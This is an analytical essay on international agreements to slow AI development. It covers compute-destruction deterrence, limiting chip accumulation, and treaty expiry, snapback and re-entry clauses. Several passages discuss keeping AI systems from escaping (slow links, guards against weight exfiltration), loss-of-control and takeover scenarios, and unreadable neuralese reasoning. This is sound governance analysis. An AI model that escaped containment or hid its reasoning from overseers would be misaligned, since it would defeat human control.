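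By then the defector could also have millions of expert-level AI systems looking for weaknesses in the monitoring. Davidson proposes that developers everywhere train their models to refuse this work. He admits that this is tricky, because the people who strengthen the monitoring have to look for the same weaknesses.

Kokotajlo's answer relies on publishing the research. If government auditors visited once a month, a company could do what it liked between visits or pass off dangerous work as harmless. Under Plan A, the research data centres' activity logs would appear on a public website in real time, and rival companies with every reason to complain would read them. That should catch a company that openly does something reckless. It would help less against Davidson's defector, who has tampered with the equipment that produces the logs.

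Some of the plan's other features do help. Alexander describes data centres with outside connections so slow that copying a model's weights over the network would take decades, and with guards who search people for USB drives. These limits are meant to keep an AI system from getting out. A state that owns the building would find them easier to get round than the AI would, but foreign inspectors would be watching.

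How quickly violations must be spotted depends on how fast an intelligence explosion could go. One reader of the cross-posted *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objected that some experiments take a week however many chips a researcher has, so nobody could make a year's progress in a day. If that's right, a delay of a few days would be tolerable. Another reader, in a reply to Forethought, thought good enough verification would solve most of the problems with MACD.

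Noticing a defection is no use if destroying the data centres takes too long. Davidson imagines the defector secretly disabling the shutdown mechanism in its chips, then disrupting the rival's forces and parachuting in its own troops to hold the data centres for a few days. That would defeat both routes. He proposes banning each country's military from going anywhere near the country that hosts its data centres. This seems a sensible addition, and it would be a small concession compared with everything else the parties would have agreed to.

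He also points out that the scheme becomes awkward with more than two serious competitors. If Europe caught up and put half its data centres within China's reach and half within America's, the United States could destroy only half of Europe's compute and would have to trust China to destroy the rest. China and Europe could also race together, and the Americans could not stop them. Chips that needed "continue" messages from both Washington and Beijing would solve this in theory, since either capital could then shut down all of Europe's machines. But Europe would be relying on two rivals to keep its economy running, and everyone would again depend on electronic shutdown alone.

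### Why leaders might refuse to do it

Davidson worries most that a government could detect a violation in time and have the means to respond, but choose not to. He argues that it is misleading to compare "mutually assured compute destruction" to its namesake in nuclear deterrence, mutually assured destruction.

The United States refrains from a nuclear attack on Russia because Russia would fire back. By the time Russia's leaders had to choose, the missiles would be on their way and they would have little left to protect. Under MACD, the forbidden act is a research programme rather than an attack. If the United States started one, China's data centres would still be running and its economy still growing. China would have to be the first to destroy anything, and it would lose its own data centres in return. Fear of that loss would discourage China from punishing the violation, which weakens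 the deterrent against cheating.

Destroying the computing power would also be enormously expensive, because the factories and robots would have to go as well as the data centres. Ordinary people and companies would feel the losses immediately, while the danger averted would still be disputed. Davidson recalls that Nvidia successfully lobbied the American government to lift export controls on its chips. The lobbying against destroying most of the physical economy would be far heavier. The leaders who signed the deal may have left office by then, and their successors may be less afraid of AI. A government could lose just by taking a few days to decide.

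When 80,000 Hours put this to Kokotajlo, he agreed that the costs would be huge and said that they should be. If destruction were cheap, governments would threaten it over tariffs. He wants it to be so expensive that a country would use it only against something it feared more, such as a rival about to take over the world, and would handle anything less alarming through ordinary diplomacy.

He also described how the threat might fail. Some years into the deal, there has been real progress on safety, and a new American president favours AI. American companies announce that they can now reach superintelligence safely and start letting their systems improve themselves. Other governments are not convinced, but they aren't frightened enough to wreck their own economies. The Americans go ahead, betting that the threat won't be carried out, and everyone else hopes for the best. Kokotajlo thinks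 this would still be much better than the present course, because the world would have had several years to study the problem and the other governments, having seen the evidence, would have judged the danger to be modest.

He acknowledges that this judgement could be wrong. His greatest fear about the plan is that regulators will approve something dangerous because they underestimate it. MACD gives no protection in that case, since nobody destroys anything unless they are afraid. The new chips would also leave less time to correct the mistake than if it were made without a deal. Whether the world would still be better off with the deal depends on how dangerous the default path is. Kokotajlo thinks loss of control is more likely than not under current conditions, so the deal looks good to him. Someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent could reasonably reject it.

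The chips with fixed weights would make it easier to order the destruction, because a country could keep running its hospitals and offices afterwards. But Kokotajlo wants destruction to stay expensive, and the better each side can cope without its data centres, the more tempting it becomes to threaten destruction in a trade dispute. The parties would have to keep the harm high enough to deter frivolous use but low enough to allow serious use, and adjust it as their economies changed.

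Davidson offers a more drastic remedy, in which highly reliable AI systems would bomb the data centres whenever they detected a violation, without waiting for human approval. This would remove the hesitation, but it would also require a definition of "violation" precise enough for a machine to apply, and the plan does not have one.

### Deciding what counts as a violation

The blogger 1a3orn's related objection, in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, is that *AI 2040* explains in detail how the two countries would watch each other's chips and destroy them, but hardly explains how they would decide together what the chips may be used for.

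In the scenario's main example, set in 2031, a Chinese company gets promising results in continual learning, which would let an AI system pick up new skills on the job. This would be very valuable, but it would also undermine safety testing, because testers examine a model before release, and this one would keep changing afterwards. Chinese regulators think it is fine, while American regulators think it should be banned. The dispute goes up to the two presidents, who bargain, threaten and yell at each other until Xi agrees to a ban, provided the United States adopts it too. The scenario's general prediction is that a practice will be banned when most countries consider it unsafe, "weighted by bargaining clout".

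1a3orn replies that agreements exist to replace this kind of contest. For example, the World Trade Organization's dispute procedure is supposed to let countries reach results other than those raw power would dictate. A government about to give a rival power over its economy would want to know what happens between the first complaint and the destruction of its data centres. 1a3orn asks whether, without an answer, the plan is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis".

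One of the scenario's authors replied in the comments that the team had debated how much structure to include and still thought it had chosen well. He invited readers to propose a better design, but argued that even without one, open research and the threat of destruction would be clearly better than no agreement.

1a3orn replies that the missing structure would keep governments from signing in the first place. They would be accepting a definite risk, giving a rival a way to switch off their economy, to reduce a vague risk from AI. The rival might also use that power for reasons unrelated to AI. If China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's, China could come out ahead by triggering the destruction of both countries' chips. Chinese leaders, in turn, might worry about an erratic American president. 1a3orn also notes that nuclear deterrence has radar, so everyone knows when missiles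 are in the air. This deal would instead rely on a panel of experts, who are known for disagreeing, to announce that an intelligence explosion has begun or may have begun.

This criticism seems right, but it may be easier to answer than Davidson's. Plan A's governments could adopt escalating measures like those in the MIRI draft. Kokotajlo already describes a similar approach, with tariffs and withheld Olympic invitations as the milder steps. A vote on what to ban is much harder to arrange. 1a3orn suspects that any tie-breaking rule the United States accepted would be unacceptable to China, and vice versa. MIRI's answer was to give each country a veto. Under Plan A, neither can block the other by voting, so the stronger or more frightened country gets its way.

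On 3 August, Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he might regret that almost nothing important happens in the published scenario until the deal with China. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first, partly because a working domestic version would make the deal easier to get. Domestic regulation would also help if the deal collapsed, because an American law on training runs and the agency that applied it would remain in place unless Congress abolished them.

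Kokotajlo has been just as open about the danger of building up more computing power. Davidson would start the slowdown by banning new data centres and chip factories and letting AI improve through better software, because governments could add chips later but would be very reluctant to destroy existing ones. Kokotajlo calls this a "very reasonable alternative" and says he would be very happy with a version of Plan A that adopted it.

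## Limiting the computing power that accumulates during a pause

Under Davidson's alternative to Plan A, the number of chips would stay roughly the same while the software slowly improved. If the agreement then broke down, anyone who wanted to race would have about as much computing power as before the deal, and nobody would have to destroy anything.

Davidson, a senior research fellow at Forethought who used to work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, published the idea in July 2026. He is broadly sympathetic to Plan A and had already raised the problem in comments on a draft. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* calls Davidson's criticism constructive. He leans towards starting with software but isn't sure it is safer, and he suspects the AI Futures Project isn't sure either.

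### Two kinds of dry tinder

*Dry tinder* is anything that accumulates under an agreement and would speed up a race if the agreement broke down. The obvious kind is chips, and the other is unused methods. Plan A requires companies to publish even the methods that governments then ban as too dangerous to use, and a banned method stays in the published paper. In the scenario, governments ban continual learning in 2031, so a company that broke the rules in 2038 could use it and any other methods banned in the seven years since. In the Forethought essay, Davidson expects such a company to gain a big advantage almost at once. MACD would not address this because it destroys only hardware.

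Both kinds of tinder would make the race faster and let more competitors into it. In the units of the previous section, the United States had 80 units of compute before the deal, and the world has about a million in 2040. A company with a thousandth of the 2040 total would have 1,000 units, more than twelve times what the United States had before the deal. If 80 units are enough for a dangerous intelligence explosion, the world of 2040 has enough chips for about 12,500 of them, though far fewer organisations would hold 80 units each.

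The number of possible competitors matters even while the deal holds. Davidson points out that a government has a reason to go first if it suspects a rival of preparing a secret intelligence explosion. As computing power accumulates, governments have more rivals to suspect every year, which makes a breakdown more likely as well as more dangerous.

### How much faster the race would go

Davidson's estimate combines two figures from the AI Futures Project. In the scenario, compute grows a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, and each tenfold rise makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster.

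A hundredfold rise is two tenfold rises, each of which makes the explosion five times faster, so an explosion after a breakdown in 2033 would be 5 × 5 = 25 times faster than one in 2030. There would have been four tenfold rises by 2040, making the explosion 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 times faster, which Davidson rounds to 600. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take 15 days in 2033 and 14 hours in 2040.

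The fivefold figure matters most, because the calculation applies it four times over. Nobody has ever observed an intelligence explosion, so the figure comes from a model, and it may not stay the same across a ten-thousandfold increase. Lower values give much slower races:

| Speed-up for each tenfold rise in compute | Speed-up by 2033 | One year becomes | Speed-up by 2040 | One year becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
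| 2 times | 4 times | 91 days | 16 times | 23 days |
| 3 times | 9 times | 41 days | 81 times | 4.5 days |
| 5 times | 25 times | 15 days | 625 times | 14 hours |

If inspectors took three days to notice a violation in 2040, their governments would still have almost three weeks to act in the top row, but in the bottom row it would already be too late.

The growth rates are also assumptions. For the years after 2033, Davidson uses a value near the middle of the scenario's range. With the fivefold figure, an explosion in 2040 would last about 37 hours at the slow end of that range and about five hours at the fast end.

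The calculation also counts all the world's chips as belonging to one competitor, but correcting for this barely matters. America's share would shrink, so its own stock would grow only about 4,400-fold. Its explosion would then be about 350 times faster, lasting about 25 hours.

The earlier objection about week-long experiments matters more. If experiments do take a week, the 2040 figure of 14 hours is impossible, while the 2033 figure of 15 days leaves room for two rounds. The 2033 figure is therefore easier to believe.

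### Why start with software

Davidson argues mainly for keeping options open. Whether it is safer to grow through chips or through software depends on things nobody knows yet, such as whether governments can destroy data centres fast enough, whether inspectors can find every covert project, and whether humans would let AI systems decide when to destroy the data centres. The parties will learn a lot about these questions in the first few years of an agreement, so they should begin with the policy that is easier to change.

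If they freeze the number of chips and find out in 2034 that they can't trust the new, more efficient models, they can lift the freeze, build data centres and go back to less efficient models that people understand. Davidson admits this would take a while. Even at the scenario's fastest growth rate, a hundredfold increase would take almost three years, and they would need the factories first.

Suppose instead that they build, and find out in 2034 that nobody can destroy data centres quickly enough. To switch to software, they would have to demolish most of what they had built since 2030, including factories that by then would have owners, workers and customers in every country that signed.

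The option-value argument has a gap, because software progress can't be reversed either. But Plan A has much the same weakness, since it publishes even the methods it bans, so the argument still holds as a comparison between these two plans. It would be weaker against a plan that held back both chips and research.

### What the world would give up

The strongest reason to build more chips is still that they let developers improve AI systems while keeping their reasoning readable, an advantage that Davidson calls "a big deal". With a fixed stock of chips, developers who want better systems would have to turn sooner to more efficient designs, including ones that reason in neuralese instead of readable text.

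He replies that somebody will eventually have to make such designs safe. Otherwise, the unused methods remain as tinder for as long as the ban lasts, unless trustworthy AI systems can enforce it indefinitely. Under either plan, researchers would use readable AI systems to help develop safe unreadable ones. Plan A would give them very capable helpers, while Davidson's alternative would give them weaker ones but leave less tinder around during the work.

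The number of AI researchers working on safety could matter as much as their ability. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that a decade would probably not be enough for human researchers to solve the safety problem alone. His hope depends on something like a billion AI researchers thinking at a hundred times human speed. If running them takes all the compute that exists in 2040, the compute that exists in 2030 could run only 100,000 of them. Better software would make up part of the difference, but that is the kind of software the AI researchers were supposed to check.

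Covert projects are the other difficulty, because they can copy better software but not extra chips. In the earlier example, inspectors had to account for 99 per cent of the world's compute. That share rises to 99.9 per cent if the total grows tenfold, or if a leaked method lets a covert project manage with a tenth of the chips. A freeze on chips therefore makes inspection easier only if covert projects don't obtain more efficient software.

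Davidson suggests three ways to keep it there. Companies could guard their methods better. They could favour methods that work only at very large scale, which would be useless to a project with a few thousand chips. They could also design chips and software for each other, so that stolen software ran badly on other chips. One commenter on the announcement of *AI 2040* thinks that about 90 per cent of progress in AI methods depends on scale. The comment gives no source for the figure, but if it is roughly right, developers would give up little by following the second suggestion.

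A reader who replied to Forethought worried about the remaining methods, because somebody might invent a kind of AI that learns from far less data and keeps learning on the job, and progress would then jump without warning. Growth in chips is easier to foresee. A commenter on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a survey of responses to the scenario, argued that sudden breakthroughs that need far less compute than the leading companies have are rare. That is somewhat reassuring, but people would presumably search harder for such breakthroughs if they couldn't buy more chips.

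### Which is easier to control

The same Forethought reader argued that software is harder to govern than chips, and recalled 1a3orn's complaint that Plan A has no procedure for deciding which research to ban. This is true, but it is a strange reason to prefer Plan A, under which regulators would have to hold back nearly all software progress while compute grows ten-thousandfold.

A commenter on the *AI 2040* announcement described how that might go. An Indian company publishes a paper about a dataset that makes its AI "smoother" to use. Some academics suspect that the model has also become smarter and that the paper leaves out how. The American institute responsible has 200 staff, who are also handling complaints about bias and about a data centre that harms fish. It takes months to raise the matter with the president, and by then European and American companies have copied the technique.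 The commenter doubts that regulators could slow software progress by more than half, but has far more confidence in their ability to control chips and factories, which are physical objects.

In Plan A, compulsory publication was meant to help, since a company has less reason to pay for research that its rivals can copy at once. Another commenter says that Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the scenario, has since said on a podcast that most of the effect has to come from regulation.

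If chips are the easiest thing to control, that seems a better argument for limiting their number than for making more. A freeze would also slow software progress, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. A commenter who favours this version, which they call "Plan A*", thinks that in many cases it would provide 15 to 30 more years on its own.

### How tight the limit should be

A ban on new factories wouldn't by itself freeze the number of AI chips, because existing factories would keep making them. Suppose half of the world's AI chips were made in the past year and each lasts five years. If output stayed level, the stock would grow to two and a half times its present size before chips wore out as fast as new ones were made. On the fivefold assumption, that growth would make an intelligence explosion nearly twice as fast. Freezing the stock would require a cap on production, like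 the optional one in the MIRI draft.

There are also many options between a freeze and Plan A. If compute grew at the scenario's slower, post-2034 rate from the start, it would increase about a hundredfold by 2040 instead of ten-thousandfold. The one-year explosion would then take 15 days in 2040, compared with 14 hours under Plan A. Regulators would still have a growing supply of chips for readable models, but each tenfold increase would take five years.

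The commenter who invented the Indian company would go much further and dismantle the supply chain, along with a large share of existing chips. They estimate that rebuilding the industry and training cutting-edge systems again would take 10 to 20 years after a breakdown, which leaves time to revive the agreement. One person replies that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but points out that 100,000 hidden chips, which matter little in a world full of data centres, might matter a great deal in a world without them.

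The commenter answers that hidden chips would mostly wear out within about five years and that spies would probably find the project. A clever AI system in a basement would also be less dangerous if there were no large clusters or robot factories to take over. This seems right as long as inspectors keep looking. Another participant objects that a pause in which nobody builds or uses better AI achieves much less, because it produces little new safety research.

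### Where the disagreement lies

Growing compute is the better choice if the deal holds, and limiting it is better if the deal fails. How much better depends on how dangerous a race would have been anyway. Let *p* be the chance of a breakdown. Suppose that growing compute lowers the risk of catastrophe by *g* percentage points if the deal holds, because people can read what the models are thinking, and raises it by *h* points if the deal fails, because of the tinder. Growing compute is then the better bet when

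(1 − *p*) × *g* > *p* × *h*

Two people might both put *g* at 5 points (all the numbers here are invented) but disagree about *h*. The first thinks an ordinary race would end in catastrophe 95 per cent of the time and a race with tinder 99 per cent, so *h* is only 4. That person should favour more chips unless the chance of breakdown is above 56 per cent. The second puts the ordinary risk at 10 per cent, perhaps because a shortage of chips would prevent an intelligence explosion, and the risk with tinder at 60 per cent, so *h* is 50. That person should oppose more chips even if the chance of breakdown is only 10 per cent.

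Kokotajlo thinks a race would more likely than not end in loss of control, which helps explain why he can accept so much computing power accumulating during a pause. He puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at roughly 15 per cent. That is a great improvement by his estimate, but someone who puts the risk without a deal at 10 per cent would consider Plan A worse than no deal.

The formula still favors Plan A too much because it uses the same *p* for both policies. Each government would have more reason to break the deal first if its rival could finish in a day than if the rival needed a year.

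## Writing expiry, renewal and re-entry into the agreement

A deal's wording also affects how likely it is to break down, because it may leave governments no lawful way to loosen the limits or rejoin after leaving. Finke wants negotiators to agree before signing on how the limits will end.

His paper assumes that the NATO countries and China cap the compute used in a training run, that some weaker countries stay outside the agreement, and that nobody can switch off anyone else's chips. Meeting a *relaxation condition* loosens the limits, here by raising the cap, while meeting a *termination condition* ends the agreement for good. He expects the parties to raise the cap in steps rather than abolish it all at once.

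Existing treaties offer few models for an expiry clause. Finke surveyed nine treaties on weapons and the environment, including the NPT, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Paris climate agreement. None sets criteria for ending the whole agreement, and they mostly cover how a single state may leave. This omission matters little for a ban on germ weapons, which hardly anyone hopes to lift, but it matters more for a cap on a technology that most of the signatories eventually want.

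### Choosing a condition

Finke grades the options on four criteria:

- Accuracy: does the condition track the real danger, even if companies try to meet it on paper or someone tries to keep it unmet?
- Verifiability: can the parties agree on whether it has come true?
- Sovereignty: how much freedom does a state keep to change its mind about AI?
- Precedent: has something like it worked in earlier treaties?

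He would give accuracy the most weight, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. That order assumes the signatories fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s.

| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition at all | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
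| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions specified later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

"Preparedness" covers safety research and society's ability to cope with AI's effects. It is the only option with high accuracy, but it is hard to measure. Finke describes a trial in which testers spent 3,000 hours attacking one system's safeguards, and none got harmful answers on all ten test cases. In a later public challenge, several people did so within five days. A treaty that relied on the first result would have raised its cap too soon.

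Some of the other conditions are easy to manipulate. Anyone can check whether there have been recent AI accidents, but a person who wanted the limits to stay could cause one. A few years without accidents under the cap are also weak evidence about what would happen above it. If the limits can end only once there is a joint global project that includes a particular country, that country can keep them in force by staying out.

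Without any condition, the parties would fall back on general treaty law. A state can usually leave a treaty that has no exit clause only if the others consent, or if the parties meant to allow it. It can also plead a fundamental change of circumstances that the parties did not foresee. Finke thinks the emergence of an outsider with a realistic chance of overtaking the signatories might count as such a change. But he also asks negotiators to plan for this case, and once they had discussed it, they could hardly claim not to have foreseen it.

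### Five years, then a vote

He recommends applying the cap at once and postponing the hard part, which is setting the conditions for relaxing it. A new organisation would work these out during the agreement's five-year term. The conditions must cover AI systems that escape human control, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. If the parties can't agree on them after five years, they may extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

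The idea comes from the treaties on the ozone layer. In 1985 the Vienna Convention committed states mainly to research, and two years later the Montreal Protocol set binding limits. Finke thinks AI is developing too fast for that order, so he would start with the limits and then use research to decide how to lift them.

This is sensible, but it means nobody can yet judge the plan by his most important criterion. It also favours whoever wants the limits gone, because an extension needs agreement and a government that prefers to race can refuse. Under the MIRI draft, the limits continue until both the United States and China agree to lift them, which favours the more frightened of the two. Finke mentions a variant in which the consent of some signatories would be enough to move to the next phase. That would stop a small country from holding up the rest, but the United States and China would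 presumably both insist on being among those whose consent counts.

A failed renewal is a breakdown, even if nobody has cheated or withdrawn. (The US-Russian nuclear treaty New START ended in 2026, after the one extension its text allowed.) But it leaves more behind than most breakdowns, because by then the new organisation would have staff and up to five years of records. The organisation could continue working if the founders gave it a mandate and a budget that didn't expire with the cap. Finke does not say what would happen to it.

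### Four months or twelve

Any signatory could also leave early by citing extraordinary events and giving four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest frontier data centre so far took to build. The fastest planned gigawatt-scale data centre would take 12 months, but Finke uses the shorter time. If signatories gave notice when an outsider began construction, they would be free to train larger systems by the time the outsider could switch on its chips.

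Four months' notice is fairly short for a treaty. Finke puts it at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau (2010) analysed in *Exit, No Exit*. It also suits only a high compute cap. Finke assumes a cap roughly equal to the compute that a single American data centre contributes to a frontier run. MIRI's cap is so low that a thousand H100s would reach it in 12 days. An outsider would hardly need a new building for that, so four months' notice would come far too late.

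Finke's four-month notice period protects the parties from an outsider, and MIRI's 12-month period from a member that leaves. Under Finke's proposal, a departing state keeps its chips, and the others have four months to persuade it to stay or prepare to race. Negotiators could include both periods, for example four months if the parties confirm that an outsider is building, and 12 months otherwise.

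*How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) treats exit clauses as insurance for the states that join, and long notice periods as a guard against sudden, opportunistic exits. The paper also notes that little is known about whether these provisions affect states' decisions to join in practice.

A notice period can give a state time to reverse its decision to withdraw. North Korea gave notice of withdrawal from the NPT in 1993 but suspended it just before it took effect. When it announced its withdrawal again in 2003, it claimed that only one day of the three-month notice period remained. (Finke gives the period as six months, but the treaty sets it at three.) An AI agreement should require a state that cancels its notice to serve the full notice period if it later decides to withdraw again.

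### Preparing for the last day

Everyone knows in advance when a five-year agreement ends. Finke warns that developers who expect no renewal will spend the remaining time preparing for the agreement to end, and that lobbyists will have a date to work toward. The parties might then have to restrict those preparations too, which would make the agreement harder to enforce.

In the 1930s, Britain prepared to build new battleships before a ban on starting them expired. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had limited the battleships of five powers, and the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, signed in London in 1930, barred them from laying keels for replacements from 1931 to 1936. Without breaking the rules, Britain ordered the *Prince of Wales* in July 1936, while the ban still applied, and laid the keels of that ship and the *King George V* on 1 January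 1937, the first day after it ended.

A cap on training runs has the same weakness. While it is in force, developers could buy chips, build data centres and test their methods on a smaller scale, then start a large run as soon as it expires. Raising the cap in small steps would help, because developers would gain less from stockpiling chips if they could use only slightly more compute each year. But the agreement would have to remain in force for those steps to limit developers.

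The naval treaty also shows how an orderly ending can go wrong. It was to run until 31 December 1936, and to continue after that unless one of the powers gave two years' notice. Japan's notice arrived on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline, as Hull (1934), the US Secretary of State, confirmed in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*. That notice ended the treaty for all five powers on the earliest date its text allowed, less than 15 years after its signing. Finke mistakenly writes that Japan gave notice "at the end of the 24-year period", but the treaty had no such period.

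The error affects his argument for leaving out the withdrawal clause if no outsider could catch up. He bases that argument partly on the Washington treaty's "relative success", but one state ended that treaty under terms that let any single state do so.

Japan objected to the ratio, which allowed it three tons of battleship for every five allowed to Britain or the United States. Its ambassador wrote in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State* that his government wanted to end the ratio system. If an AI agreement gave China a tenth of America's reserve of compute, as Plan A's figures would, China would probably make a similar complaint at the first renewal.

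It is worth copying the clause in the Washington treaty that required all five powers to meet within a year once any of them gave notice to end the treaty. They met in London in December 1935. Japan walked out the next month, but Britain, France and the United States signed a weaker treaty in March 1936. So the compulsory meeting preserved some of the agreement, although it couldn't keep Japan, whose participation mattered most.

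### Restoring restrictions by snapback

A *snapback* clause restores earlier restrictions without a new agreement. The best-known one belongs to the 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six powers: the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions, including those of the UN Security Council. If Iran cheated, Russia or China could have vetoed any new sanctions. Resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal, got round this by changing the question the Council would vote on:

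1. A participant in the deal notifies the Council of what it believes is a serious failure to keep the deal.
2. The Council has 30 days to pass a resolution that *keeps the sanctions lifted*.
3. If no such resolution passes, six earlier resolutions apply again.

A veto could therefore bring the sanctions back, but it could not stop them.

The United States tried to use the clause in August 2020, two years after it had left the deal, arguing that the resolution still named it as a participant. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members rejected the claim, and the sanctions stayed lifted. Britain, France and Germany tried in August 2025. A resolution to keep the sanctions lifted won only four votes on 19 September, and they returned at the end of the month. Iran, Russia and China called the move void, arguing that the Europeans had broken their own commitments and had not gone through the deal's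 dispute procedure.

The timing was partly a result of the drafting. Resolution 2231 and its snapback clause were due to expire on 18 October 2025, so the Europeans would lose the option of using the clause if they waited past that date.

Snapback formally restored the sanctions, but it could not make Russia and China enforce them. It also did not revive the 2015 limits, which Iran had been exceeding since 2019. Iran had enriched uranium to 60 per cent, when the deal allowed 3.67, and inspectors could no longer account for the stockpile. Iranian engineers also had years of practice with better centrifuges.

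The parties to an AI agreement could attach the same reversed vote to each relaxation. If they raised the cap from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP in 2031, for example, the agreement could restore the old cap 30 days after the United States or China objected, unless both voted to keep the new one. A cautious government might accept the increase more readily if it knew it could undo it alone, which would ease the deadlock in the MIRI draft.

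Snapback would work only for things the parties can take back. A system trained in 2032 would still exist after the cap came down, so the clause would have to cover its use too, and it would do nothing about weights that were already public. If the US relaxed its export controls to reward China for joining, snapback could stop further shipments but couldn't retrieve the chips already in China. Rented access to data centres elsewhere would be easier to cut off. The "continue" messages in Plan A apply the same principle in hardware.

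The drafters would also have to say whether a state that has left the agreement can still trigger the clause. They should not let the clause expire while the danger remains.

### Coming back after leaving

The Paris Agreement shows how quickly a state can return when the text makes it easy. Its parties could not give notice of withdrawal during the first three years, and then had to wait another year for it to take effect. So although President Trump announced the American exit on 1 June 2017, the United States did not leave until 4 November 2020. Huikuri (2023) uses the agreement to show how much exit clauses matter. President Biden applied to rejoin on his first day in office, and the United States was back 30 days later, after an absence of 107 days.

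If the notice period had started with Trump's announcement, the United States would have been out for about 32 months under MIRI's 12-month notice period and about 40 months under Finke's four-month period. The slow exit gave voters time to change the government first, but it did not keep the policy going, because Trump said on the day of the announcement that the United States would stop implementing the agreement.

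The three-year bar applied only once. Trump gave notice again in January 2025, and the second exit took effect a year later. Even if the next president rejoins on the first day in office, the country will have been out for about three years.

*When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* argues that a single exit need not hasten an organisation's end, because many organisations can cope with losing an average member. Losing the United States or China would be a far greater loss for an AI agreement.

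Biden could rejoin the Paris Agreement by himself because the United States had joined by presidential decision, without a Senate vote. A formal AI treaty would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and a president who wanted to return might have to win that vote again. To avoid this, the Senate could approve a future return when it first approves the treaty. It can also become harder for a president to rejoin. Only members of the 1992 UN climate convention can join the Paris Agreement, and in January 2026 the Trump administration announced that it would leave the convention too.

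Letting states rejoin easily is riskier for an AI agreement than for a climate agreement. In 107 days, a cluster of 100,000 H100s could complete about nine training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP one after another. A state could leave, train the system it wanted and rejoin with the weights. The other members would want to know what it had done outside the agreement before readmitting it, so someone has to keep monitoring it after it leaves.

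Huikuri notes that the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects energy investments, continues to apply to existing investments for 20 years after a state withdraws. An AI agreement could similarly let inspectors keep counting the chips a state had declared before it left, as the departing government in the invented case chose to allow. Investors can enforce the energy treaty through arbitration, but nobody can make a great power admit inspectors. A government that hoped to return would still have a reason to let them in, because it could then rejoin without a long argument about what it had built in the meantime.

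## Keeping texts, tools and people ready for a second attempt

A clause that lets states rejoin an agreement is of little use until one wants to rejoin. Some authors expect governments to want strict rules only after something has gone badly wrong, and then to have only a short time to adopt them. If that's right, people who want the rules back should prepare the material governments would need while the rules are not in force.

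In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue for this kind of preparation. Their paper for Chatham House, a foreign-policy institute in London, is about creating the first binding international rules on AI, but much of their reasoning also applies to restoring old rules. They think such rules are close to impossible today because the United States has little reason to constrain its own industry by treaty, China can't accept outsiders examining its companies' model weights, and regulators lack the staff and computers to check what companies tell them. A serious AI crisis could change this by making inaction more damaging and weakening the people who normally block a decision. The opportunity would not last, because attention would move on and those opponents would regroup.

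In their account, four factors decide whether good rules follow a crisis:

- Framing: do people see an isolated fault or a threat to everyone?
- Legitimate authority: is there someone who can decide quickly and whose decisions others accept?
- Institutional pathways: are there mandates, forums or emergency procedures to work through? Crises speed these up but rarely create them.
- Aligned incentives: will enough of the important actors still want the reform once the shock has worn off?

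### What earlier crises can show

Wilkinson and colleagues take Chernobyl as an example of a disaster that made agreement possible. The reactor exploded in April 1986, and by September governments had adopted two conventions, one on reporting nuclear accidents and one on helping the country affected. The International Atomic Energy Agency gave them a place to negotiate. It also had non-binding guidelines on both subjects, written after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, so the negotiators had texts to work from.

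The financial crisis of 2007–08 is the closest of their cases to a reinstatement, because international banking rules already existed and had failed. Central banks and finance ministries had the powers and staff to act at once. Governments then agreed on stricter bank capital requirements, known as Basel III, and replaced the weak Financial Stability Forum with the stronger Financial Stability Board. It helped that the crisis hit all the major economies together and that experts broadly agreed on how it had spread.

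The other two main cases went less well. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in a day and disrupted British hospitals. Britain's new cyber security centre coordinated the response, and the government reorganised how it handles such attacks. Very little changed internationally, because no institution was responsible for acting. COVID-19 killed at least seven million people but led to few lasting arrangements for handling the next pandemic. Wilkinson and colleagues blame a weakened World Health Organization, disputes over where the virus came from, and governments that put their own vaccine supplies first. They also cite climate change as a warning that a global threat may not lead to adequate rules.

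The three main cases were chosen to differ in scale, in how far countries' fates depended on one another, and in the type of response. That is a reasonable way to learn what helps and what gets in the way, and including a failure was a good choice. But it can't show how often a crisis leads to rules, because nobody has counted the crises that led to nothing. Suppose there had been 20 comparable crises, that strong rules followed three of them, and that institutions and draft texts were ready in all three. Anyone who studied only those three would find preparation every time. But if preparation had been just as good in 12 of the other 17, strong rules would have followed in only three of the 15 well-prepared cases.

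Crises don't always lead to binding rules or joint action. Three Mile Island led to guidelines but not to a convention. In January 2020 the World Health Organization used its emergency committee and legal procedure to declare an international emergency, but this didn't get governments to act together. Rules have also come without a disaster. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit before any country had stationed them there. So the cases support only the claim that a government that wants rules will get them faster if the institutions and drafts already exist, not that a crisis will make it want them.

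### Treaties in a drawer

Wilkinson and colleagues recommend "off-the-shelf" treaties, which governments would draft in calm times and adopt when a crisis came. They would settle the scope and main obligations in advance. The rest would come in modules, so that negotiators could pick, say, the part on biological weapons and leave out the part on financial markets. Where possible, the parties would use existing bodies to enforce the treaty.

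One example of keeping a draft ready is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which phases down refrigerant gases called HFCs. American officials had a full draft years before enough countries agreed. This is good evidence for keeping drafts, but years of negotiation, not a sudden disaster, persuaded the parties.

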